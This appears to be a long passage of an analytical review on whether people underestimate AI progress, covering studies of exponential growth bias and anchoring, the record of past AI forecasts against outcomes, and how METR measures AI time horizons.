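To test how far people misjudge exponential growth, Meikle asked 455 people to guess, without calculating, what a $1 deposit would be worth after 20 and 40 years at one of six yearly growth rates.

| Yearly growth | Correct value after 20 years | Guessed too low | Correct value after 40 years | Guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | 61.0% | $45 | 79.2% |
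| 25% | $87 | 79.5% | $7,523 | 87.7% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 97.6% | $11 million | 100% |
| 100% | $1.05 million | 92.3% | $1.1 trillion | 94.9% |
| 250% | $76 billion | 98.6% | $5.8 × 10^21 | 98.6% |
| 500% | $3.7 × 10^15 | 98.6% | $1.3 × 10^31 | 94.5% |

At 50% growth over 40 years, the median guess was about $135 and the right answer was $11 million. Meikle concluded that people become less accurate as growth gets faster. His main measure was the error in dollars, which rises with the correct answer, so someone who always guessed half the correct answer would also appear to get worse. The share of people who guessed too low is better evidence, and it rose from 61% at the lowest rate to more than 90% at rates of 50% and above.

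The remaining three studies tested motivated reasoning. In one, 802 people estimated how much more intelligent humans were than computers, or the reverse, and how fast computers were improving. Meikle then showed them what their answers implied. Someone who thought that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent and that computers improved by 50% a year read that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans in 50 years. Other participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans.

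Participants agreed slightly less when the computer overtook humans than when it overtook chimpanzees, with average ratings of 4.29 and 4.54 on a seven-point scale. Among the 318 who had chosen growth of at least 50% a year, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89. This group gives the clearer test because at 50% a year, computers overtake humans within 50 years from any starting point the participants chose, while at 1% a year they mostly stay far behind and the conclusion is pleasant.

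The average of 4.31 is above the midpoint of the scale, so people leaned slightly towards agreeing, although Meikle wrote that they reject the implications of their own answers. The difference also doesn't have to come from wishful thinking. People may find it more plausible that a computer will outdo a chimpanzee because computers already do many things that no chimpanzee can. Someone who says that computers improve by 50% a year isn't committed to this continuing for 50 years, and can reasonably doubt that it will if it leads to a conclusion they find incredible.

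Another study varied how attractive the same prediction sounded. Meikle gave 639 people four statements, such as that computers and robots would be capable of most human tasks by 2060. One group read the plain statements. A second read versions with a benefit added, such as the freedom for people to pursue their passions, and a third read versions with a drawback added, such as mass unemployment. Agreement averaged 4.16 for the plain versions, 4.15 for the pleasant ones and 3.66 for the unpleasant ones. A randomly chosen reader of the pleasant versions would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the unpleasant ones about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the two versions were rated alike.

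However, the added clauses were not equally believable. If every car on the road drives itself, people can obviously sleep on the way to work. The unpleasant version said that governments would forbid people to drive, which does not follow. That is a bolder claim, so giving it a lower rating may have been sensible.

In the last study, 909 people read that computers would either help humans with their jobs or replace them, and that the number of jobs affected was growing slowly, moderately or quickly. They rated a prediction that computers would do this in essentially all jobs by a given year. Ratings averaged 4.09 for predictions of prosperity and freedom and 3.48 for predictions of unemployment and poverty. Meikle had also predicted that fast growth would make people resist the bad outcome more strongly, but he found no significant effect. This was the only direct test of whether the two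 biases reinforce each other.

The design made such an effect hard to detect. The predicted year was 4516 for slow growth, 2101 for moderate growth and 2055 for fast growth, so people had good reason to find the slow version more likely. Yet agreement fell only from 3.99 for slow growth to 3.63 for fast growth, which suggests that most participants were not thinking about dates. The date for fast growth was also wrong, since growth of 50% a year from 50,000 jobs in 2018 would reach all 125 million American jobs in about 2038.

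Surveys show little sign that people simply refuse to believe bad news about AI. Meikle cites a Gallup poll in which about three quarters of Americans expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, though most did not expect to lose their own. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked 1,026 Swedes about six possible developments. Medical breakthroughs came first, at 82.6%. Mass unemployment came second, at 40.9%, ahead of better living standards, which is not the order wishful thinking would produce. AGI came last, at 28.4%, and respondents expected it to take more than 20 years.

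Writers often accuse their opponents of motivated reasoning without testing for it. Josh May, in *Why smart people make weak arguments*, attributes the hostility of many intellectuals and artists towards AI to fear for their status. That may be true of some, but people who sell AI or have built careers on it have motives too. Meikle suggests that experts who work on the problems behind the Turing test may be too optimistic because of such motives.

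*Unaware and Unaccepting* (Meikle and Bonner, 2024) is a short paper on the same theme. The University of Kansas, where Meikle now teaches, described it in *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* (2024) as two experiments with several hundred Americans. One finding is that people reject unwelcome conclusions even when they have predicted the growth rate themselves. That matches the experiment with humans and chimpanzees, which was probably one of the two. The other is harder to identify. The university's article quotes a question about how people would feel if AI equalled human intelligence in 20 years. Participants in the dissertation's six studies were not asked this, so the paper contains at least some new material.

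In the same article, Meikle asks whether readers would rather have a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times, which he says comes to more than $184 billion. The correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

### Anchoring on today's systems

People may also expect too little of AI because of anchoring, which means starting an estimate from an available value and adjusting it too little. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for those who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65.

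Another of their experiments is closer to forecasting growth. They gave high-school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median answer was 2,250. Students who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people work out the first few steps and then adjust upwards by too little. Someone who pictures the next one or two improvements in AI and guesses the rest may do the same.

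Unlike the number on the wheel, the abilities of today's AI are evidence about future AI, so a forecaster ought to start from them. The mistake is to adjust too little from there, and nobody can tell how much is too little without knowing how far AI will get.

Anchoring can also make forecasts too early. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, give a hypothetical example of someone who is asked whether AGI will arrive before 2050. The person says no and guesses 2081, but would have guessed 2200 if nobody had mentioned 2050. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest testing whether real AI forecasts, including those of experts, shift in this way. They also report that warning people about anchors does not help much, but asking them why the anchor might be irrelevant does.

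Many people know AI mainly from one old or free chatbot. Roy-Stang and Davies warn that a policymaker who thinks only of the free version of ChatGPT will overlook the risks of other systems, including future ones. They attribute this to the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging a whole category by one typical example. Applying the heuristic to AI is again an inference. A study could easily test it by having people use either an old or a new model and then asking both groups for forecasts.

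Published descriptions of AI go out of date in the same way. Meikle quotes the opening of a 2013 textbook on judgment and decision-making, which says that recognising faces and catching a ball are "far beyond the abilities of even the most powerful computers". Two years later, an AI beat humans in an image-recognition contest.

A related mistake is to treat something that AI gets wrong today as a permanent limit. The "never" answers in Meikle's first survey suggest that some people do this, since up to 15% ruled out things that had arguably already happened. But he did not ask for their reasons, and the 73% who said that a computer would never found a religion may have been expressing a view about religion more than about computers. Assuming that every current error will soon disappear is also a mistake. Self-driving cars could handle most ordinary traffic years before companies trusted them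 in most cities, because unusual situations were much harder. A forecaster needs a reason to expect a particular weakness either to last or to disappear.

### Redefining intelligence, and the width of the human range

Critics of AI sceptics complain that whenever a machine masters a task, people stop regarding the task as a sign of intelligence. A well-known definition by the computer scientist Elaine Rich almost guarantees this. It describes AI as the study of how to make computers do things at which people are currently better. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) objects that such a definition depends on when someone applies it. Taken literally, it means a problem stops belonging to AI as soon as a computer outperforms people at it, so no success can ever count as AI.

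People can have good reasons for changing their minds about a task, however. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists several that people have given. The machine may have tried an enormous number of possibilities, or its programmers may have supplied the intelligence. The machine may also fail as soon as someone changes the task slightly. This last objection matters most to a forecaster, because a system that fails under small changes will be much less useful than its test score suggests. If critics say in advance which changes a system would have to handle, others can check their claim. Motivated reasoning becomes a more likely explanation for their change of mind if they name a new requirement only after each success.

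The closest experiment to this topic, in Santoro and Monin's *The AI Effect* (2023), concerns how people see humanity. According to Stanford's business school, people rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 traits studied, by a little on some and by a lot on others, such as personality, morality and relationships. The researchers then had about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the attributes of trees. Those who read about AI rated the distinctively human traits as more essential to being human than those who read about trees did.

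This shows that news about AI can change what people value in themselves, but not that they underestimate machines. Someone can decide that morality is the core of being human and still correctly forecast what AI will do. Santoro and Monin leave open whether people will keep looking for distinctions as AI improves or get used to it and stop.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that people also overestimate how much of the scale of intelligence humans occupy. He wrote that people treat the village idiot and Einstein as opposite ends of the scale because they mostly compare humans with each other. On a scale that includes mice, chimpanzees and all possible minds, the two would be at almost the same point, since their brains have the same basic design.

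If he is right, an AI that improves at a steady pace will seem to leap ahead. Suppose it takes 50 years to get from the level of a mouse to that of Einstein, and the whole human range takes up the last 2% of the distance. For 49 years people will call the AI stupid because it is worse than every human, and in the fiftieth it will overtake everyone. An observer who noticed only the differences between humans would think progress had suddenly sped up.

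The argument combines a psychological claim, that people see the human range as wide, with a claim about the world, that the range is narrow. Yudkowsky argued for both without running experiments. Meikle's chimpanzee study could have helped test the psychological claim, because people compared computers with either humans or chimpanzees on the same scale. But he reported only how far they agreed with the conclusions, not which ratios they chose.

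The second claim fits some tasks badly. The chess program Mac Hack won tournament games against amateurs in 1967, but no computer beat the world champion in a match until 1997. Crossing that part of the human range took 30 years, even as computers became vastly faster. In software, the gap of up to 18 times between METR's contractors and the maintainers of its code reflects experience more than intelligence, but an AI that replaces workers has to match their experience too. Yudkowsky could answer that chess and programming are narrow skills and that he meant general intelligence, but general intelligence has no agreed scale, so nobody can measure how wide the human range is.

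In the University of Kansas article, Meikle makes a similar point with genetics. He says that humans share about 99% of their DNA with chimpanzees, and that a little extra intelligence put humans at the top of the food chain. This shows that a small biological difference can have large consequences, but the difference in intelligence may still be large, because a few changes to DNA can have large effects on a brain.

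### Other biases that could affect forecasts

Roy-Stang and Davies discuss about 20 biases that might distort how people think about AI. They chose biases that seemed relevant to AI safety and dropped some because they found the evidence unconvincing. The general findings in the table come from experiments and other research that wasn't about AI, and the effects on AI forecasts are inferences.

| Bias | General finding | Possible effect on AI forecasts |
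|---|---|---|
| Availability: judging by what comes to mind easily | Vivid or repeated information sways judgment | Too high or too low, depending on which films and headlines people have seen |
| Normalcy bias: expecting events to unfold as usual | People respond slowly even to disaster warnings | Too little change |
| Confirmation bias: looking for evidence that fits one's beliefs | Only 21% of participants found a simple number rule, because most did not try to disprove their guesses | Continued belief in a trend, linear or exponential, after it has changed |
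| Overconfidence | Ranges that people were 98% sure of contained the answer much less often, for example 68% of the time | Ranges of dates that are too narrow |
| Planning fallacy | People underestimate how long projects will take | Developers' target dates that are too early |

Only normalcy bias clearly suggests that people underestimate AI. The planning fallacy suggests that they overestimate it, and the other biases could suggest either. A long list of biases is therefore not evidence that people expect too little of AI, and someone who already believes they do could easily pick out the biases that support that view.

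Roy-Stang and Davies also describe an error that could make people underrate the chance of a breakthrough. In an experiment they cite, people could bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag with 10% red marbles, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag with 90%. Most preferred the second bet, although it has a 48% chance of winning and the first has 52%. People may similarly think AGI is unlikely because each company has only a small chance of building it, and forget that only one has to succeed.

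If seven companies each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9^7, or 52%. But AI companies use similar methods and face many of the same obstacles. If they could only all succeed or all fail, the chance would stay at 10%. Someone who combines the companies' chances as if they were independent will overestimate the chance that at least one succeeds.

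Many writers on AI assume that the general findings apply. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Bartlett, says that people expect change to follow a straight line, and then describes AI as becoming more than three times as capable every year. The paper gets that figure by treating METR's seven-month doubling of the time horizon as a doubling of capability, which is also a mistake in judging growth.

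### Recent evidence of overestimation

Research on how people use AI has found that they overrate it in several ways. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which participants overestimated the abilities of AI agents compared with their own. Participants also showed a "general intelligence bias", treating different AI agents as a single intelligence despite seeing evidence to the contrary. Someone with this bias may hear that one AI solves difficult mathematics problems and assume that the chatbot on their phone can too.

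The same review reports that people's first expectations anchor their later experience. When an assistant falls short of high expectations, people come to see it more negatively and trust it less. Hype could therefore lead people to underestimate AI later, if those who expected too much of an early chatbot also dismiss its successors. This is plausible, but showing that it happens would require following the same people for several years.

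*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compares what people expect from AI with how they actually use it. Participants predicted that they would use AI on 33% of the tasks in an experiment but used it on 47%. On easy versions of the tasks, they predicted 20% and used it on 38%. The researchers found no evidence that using AI saved time or effort, although people tend to expect it to help on simple tasks. Employees surveyed by their company could therefore underestimate how much they would use AI and overestimate how much it would help.

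## Past forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened

Forecasters have predicted AI progress with specific dates and numbers since the 1950s, and enough of those dates have passed to check the predictions. Some of the field's founders expected far too much progress. Forecasts of AI test scores since 2021 have mostly been too low, a few of them by a wide margin. Forecasts of AI's real-world effects have been too high in some cases and too low in others.

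### Predictions that came too early

Herbert Simon co-wrote one of the first AI programs, which proved theorems in logic. In 1957 he predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after Simon's chess prediction. By 1985 computers could do hardly any human job from start to finish.

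Simon was too early because he underestimated how much computing power the tasks required. His mistake had little to do with exponential growth, since computing power doubled many times over those decades. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and nobody in 1957 knew that beating a champion would take a search on that scale.

Developers of self-driving cars made similar errors. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience the technology within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee riding in each car. Brin's forecast was about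 three years too early if service in part of one metropolitan area counts, and Musk's was off by much more. Both men had a product to promote, so their dates may not have been their best guesses.

### Forecasts of test scores since 2021

The best-known underestimate comes from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, launched in August 2021. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for prizes by predicting the best AI scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. For June 2022, the forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%.

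Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports that the forecasters had thought both results very unlikely, placing them in the far tails of their probability distributions. AI's ability to recognise actions in videos also improved somewhat faster than they expected, but its resistance to images altered to fool it improved somewhat more slowly than forecast.

The contest's software limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, thought there was a 40% chance that this explained his miss on MMLU, but was fairly sure it did not explain his miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid a respected forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. They gave only about a one-in-four chance of a MATH score above 50.3% by 2026, and it came in 2022. Steinhardt suspected most machine learning researchers would have done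 even worse, but nobody had recorded their predictions.

Some forecasters did better in the next round. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compares the June 2023 results with his own published predictions. The MATH score was slightly below his median and the MMLU score somewhat above it, and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters missed again on MMLU. In July 2022, their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, lower than the 74.2% Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing models would already give. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%.

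A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 people, some experts on the topics and others superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities they assigned to four AI outcomes that later occurred.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
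| The score AI reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four outcomes depended on better language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than four separate ones. The same participants overestimated progress in green technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the surprise. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

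Across all 38 questions that the institute could score, individual forecasters failed to beat either a formula that extended the current trend or one that assumed nothing would change. The result is therefore weak support for trusting trends in AI. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that barely moved, which favored the no-change formula, but that formula would have done terribly on the AI benchmarks.

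People who follow AI closely have done better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores predictions that 421 people made around the start of 2025. Most had heard about the survey through an AI newsletter or posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| Quantity | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
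|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems, human baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
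| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two scores in the table jumped when OpenAI announced its model o3 while the survey was open. The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The largest errors were for revenue and public concern. Even this enthusiastic group expected only about half the actual revenue, and they expected three times the actual level of public concern. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

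The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In late 2025 it asked about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In the first tests on such problems, reported in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, no model solved any. The panel's median expert predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

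The test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33%, which looks like five years of progress in a few weeks, means five correct solutions. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to those AI had already solved. The median expert's forecast was still too low, but a miss of a few problems on a small test is weak evidence about how fast AI is progressing in general.

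### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 a team led by Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their median dates with events up to 2023. Six milestones arrived later than predicted or were overdue, and six arrived earlier. Only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% confidence range. They had expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, but it had not done so by 2023.

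Alexander's 2023 count could not include forecasts that were still far from due, unless AI had already met them. The researchers had predicted that AI would match the top competitors in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, in 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best human score was 90. If DeepSeek's test was sound, that forecast was about 25 years too late. The count could not have shown an equally large error for a forecast that was too early, because it was made only seven years after the forecasts, so none could be more than seven years overdue.

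Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and the new forecasts were much less accurate. By the time Alexander wrote, nine milestones had happened earlier than the researchers predicted and none later. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, a program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the researchers predicted this would happen in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and, according to the judges, met five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

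Alexander suggests that people answer such questions by picking a number of years that sounds reasonable, so they would say a task that seems hard but possible is six years away whether they were asked in 2016 or 2022. Between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, half the six-year shift that this habit alone would produce. If Alexander is right, the researchers surveyed in 2016 were partly lucky that the technology arrived on a schedule that sounded reasonable. Neither survey would then be good evidence that researchers extend a curve too slowly, since many of them may not have been extending a curve at all.

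Predictions of human-level AI depend even more on how the question is worded. Some researchers estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could take over every occupation, which Grace regarded as the same question in different words.

| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
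| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The later figures come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and researchers checked. The forecast date for automating every occupation moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in a single year. Forecasts on Metaculus have also moved in both directions. Sarma and colleagues report that its estimates for general AI fell from about 50 years away to about five by 2025, which would put it around 2030. In July 2026, its median date for the first general AI system was October 2032.

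None of these dates has arrived, so nobody can say which were too late. The shift towards earlier dates shows that researchers in 2023 thought their predecessors had been too cautious, and some forecasters read it as an admission that researchers had underestimated AI. But the researchers in 2023 may have overreacted to ChatGPT, which had come out less than a year before.

### AI 2027 and the comparison with COVID-19

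In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build AI far beyond human ability within three years. *AI 2027* made unusually specific predictions. For example, it predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best published score was about 75%. The group later graded the scenario and estimated that AI was advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, then raised the estimate to about 75%.

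In the scenario, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take about 35 months and happen in early 2028. At 75%, it would take about 31 months and happen in late 2027. The scenario was too fast, but by less than critics who called it science fiction would have expected. This calculation assumes that progress continues at the same fraction of the scenario's pace. Most of the scenario's dramatic developments result from AI speeding up AI research in 2027, and progress in 2025 is only a weak test of whether that will happen.

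Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in a widely read September 2025 essay, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, that forecasts should follow the exponential trend in AI progress. He compared the reaction to AI with the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people dismissed the danger because case numbers were still small, even though they were doubling every few days. He argued that people make the same error when they try a chatbot, see it make mistakes and conclude that AI will never do their job. Using METR's time horizons and an OpenAI test of professional work, he predicted that AI would work on its own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. He also predicted that at least one model would match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026, and that models would frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027.

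The first prediction came true on the measure he was using. METR put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, and that of Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March, at 16 hours or more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, but 12 hours would still be well above eight after a cut of that size. But a worker who fails half the time would not normally be considered able to work alone for a day, and at 80% success, Mythos Preview's horizon was only 3 hours and 6 minutes.

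His second prediction also came true early, if judged by OpenAI's GDPval test. In GDPval, professionals from 44 occupations compare AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that the professionals judged GPT-5.2's work at least as good as the expert's in 70.9% of comparisons. But GDPval's assignments come with the necessary files and instructions, whereas finding out what needs doing is a large part of most professional jobs. Schrittwieser chose measures that had a good trend to extend, and his success shows that those trends continued for at least several more months.

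The comparison with COVID-19 illustrates the danger of extrapolating exponential growth as much as the danger of ignoring it. Johns Hopkins University counted fewer than 100 confirmed cases in the United States on 1 March 2020 and about 190,000 on 31 March, so people who saw the danger on 1 March were right. But a forecast that assumed the same rate of growth in April would have predicted more than 360 million cases, more than the country's population. The count at the end of April was about 1.1 million, partly because people had started staying at home.

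Epidemiologists also knew that cases were doubling because each infected person infected several others, and that this would continue until people changed their behaviour or became immune. Nobody can comparably explain why time horizons double or what would make them stop doubling. The comparison with an epidemic is a good reason not to judge a fast-growing quantity by its present size, but it gives no reason to think that AI is growing like an epidemic in its first month rather than its second.

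### Why the record is hard to read

Forecasts about benchmarks will tend to include more underestimates than forecasts about all the things people would like AI to do, because researchers build benchmarks from tasks that current AI does badly. Scores therefore start low and have far more room to rise than to fall. Scores on a new benchmark can also jump just because people start working on it. A reader of Steinhardt's first post gave the example of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication.

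Forecasters who predict specific events more often err in the other direction, by expecting them too soon. The yearly State of AI Report publishes about ten predictions for the coming year and later grades them in public. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, it graded 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Each prediction names an event and a deadline, so a wrong one usually means that the event didn't happen in time, and the count leaves out developments that the report didn't foresee.

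The rules for judging forecasts also cause problems. Participants in the 2025 survey predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in four areas, but the company dropped one of the areas, persuasion, before the year ended. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) returns to a January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI produced a run of new proofs, the prediction seemed to have failed, but on closer inspection the result was ambiguous. The panel's question about AGI avoids this problem by asking when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which makes it partly a forecast of other people's opinions.

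Forecasters disagree about how good AI is at forecasting. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver guessed that AI would match the best human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen guessed one or two. Around the same time, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reported an error score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to win on this test by 2028. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the institute's description of superforecasters as bullish about AI.

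By July 2026 the institute had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If that is correct, Cowen's guess was about right and Silver's was far too slow. But in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat the best AI systems across 99 questions about events between January and May. The two contests used different questions and different people, so whether the superforecasters' own prediction was too cautious depends on which contest is used to judge it.

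A high test score also does not guarantee that an AI system will be useful in practice. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks are much tidier than real research, with quick feedback and none of the millions of lines of code that AI companies maintain. A forecaster could have predicted the RE-Bench score perfectly and still been badly wrong about how much research AI would automate. Revenue is a closer measure of usefulness, and the forecasters of 2025 underestimated it. But revenue also depends on prices and marketing, and it doesn't measure how much customers gained.

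### Whether growth bias explains the low forecasts

Exponential growth bias causes only small errors over short periods. When a quantity doubles every seven months, even a straight-line forecast is only 17% too low after a year. The MATH forecast for June 2022 was 75% too low after less than a year, so the bias can explain very little of that error.

An unforeseen breakthrough accounts for much more of the forecast's error. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began, and it was still about 7% until Google published a model called Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If the question had closed one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Scores had not followed a steady curve that the forecasters could have misjudged. The forecasters can be blamed for giving a jump too little probability, since few people had yet tried to improve on the early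 scores, but that mistake was overconfidence rather than a failure to account for compounding growth.

Hypermind's forecast for MMLU a year later was below what existing methods could probably have achieved, so breakthroughs don't explain why it was too low. Ordinary caution, or a failure to keep up with new research, is a better explanation. One participant suspected that showing the current score next to the question had anchored people who knew little about the subject. Nobody tested this, but running the same contest with and without the current score would be an easy way to do so.

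The revenue forecast was only about half the actual result, for two reasons. First, the survey gave combined annualised revenue as $4.7 billion, but this relied on a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, and by the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. The outdated starting point made the forecast too low by a factor of about 1.4. Second, the median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, and it grew about 4.8-fold, which is another factor of 1.4. Many participants wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple every year, so they were thinking in growth factors, but the factors they used were too low.

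Two questions about METR's time horizon at 80% success, which the panel answered in April and May 2026, are a better place to look for growth bias. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports each group's median forecast for the end of 2026 and its median date for a horizon of eight hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The table's two middle columns extend each group's forecast for 2026, first at a constant growth rate and then as a straight line.

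| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Eight hours, with constant growth rate | Eight hours, on a straight line | Date the group gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2027 | 2029 | 2037 |

The superforecasters gave the date that linear thinking would produce. The experts and the public gave dates even later than a straight line would give, so exponential growth bias alone can't explain their answers. They may have expected progress to slow sharply, or they may have thought the eight-hour milestone sounded difficult and picked a date that felt far enough away, as Alexander thinks the surveyed researchers did. The comparison is rough because the person who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

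The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 is almost exactly what exponential growth at METR's long-run doubling time of seven months gives. The doubling time of 131 days that METR measured for models since 2023 would have given 5.8 hours. Using the longer period of data is defensible, but it probably made the forecast too low. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey began and while it was still open, METR added Mythos Preview's result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which roughly doubled the record. That was already above the public's median forecast and about nine tenths of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. The questions for the end of 2026 remain unresolved.

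Forecasters' explanations sometimes help rule out a possible cause of their errors. Epoch AI found that some participants forecasting Cybench scores had not extended the existing trend and had only remarked that the benchmark was hard. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny. This second group misjudged companies' incentives, which would have lowered their forecasts even if they had understood the growth of AI's abilities perfectly.

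An accurate forecast can also rest on faulty reasons. Steinhardt wrote down in advance which improvements he expected to raise the MATH score. He identified most of the ones that mattered, but he forgot that larger models would also train on more data, and he did not consider that the next record-holding model might have less specialised training in mathematics than Minerva. The first omission lowered his forecast and the second raised it, so its accuracy was partly luck.

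In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of explanations from the panel to find out why some people expect fast progress and others slow. Such explanations can show which obstacles forecasters have in mind, but people may settle on a number first and look for reasons afterwards. Explanations can also be too vague to use. In the 2025 survey, Epoch AI could not tell from 22 of the 33 explanations of revenue forecasts whether the writer had understood what annualised revenue meant.

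## Whether measured AI progress is exponential

METR's time horizon is the main evidence that AI's abilities grow exponentially. It depends on about 200 tasks, mostly in software, and on a curve fitted to the results. Critics have questioned both the tasks and the curve.

### How METR gets from a stopwatch to a trend

The original study by Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a programmer between one and 30 seconds, 97 took between a minute and 30 hours, and seven were machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR sets a task's length by taking the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one programmer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, the square root of one times four.

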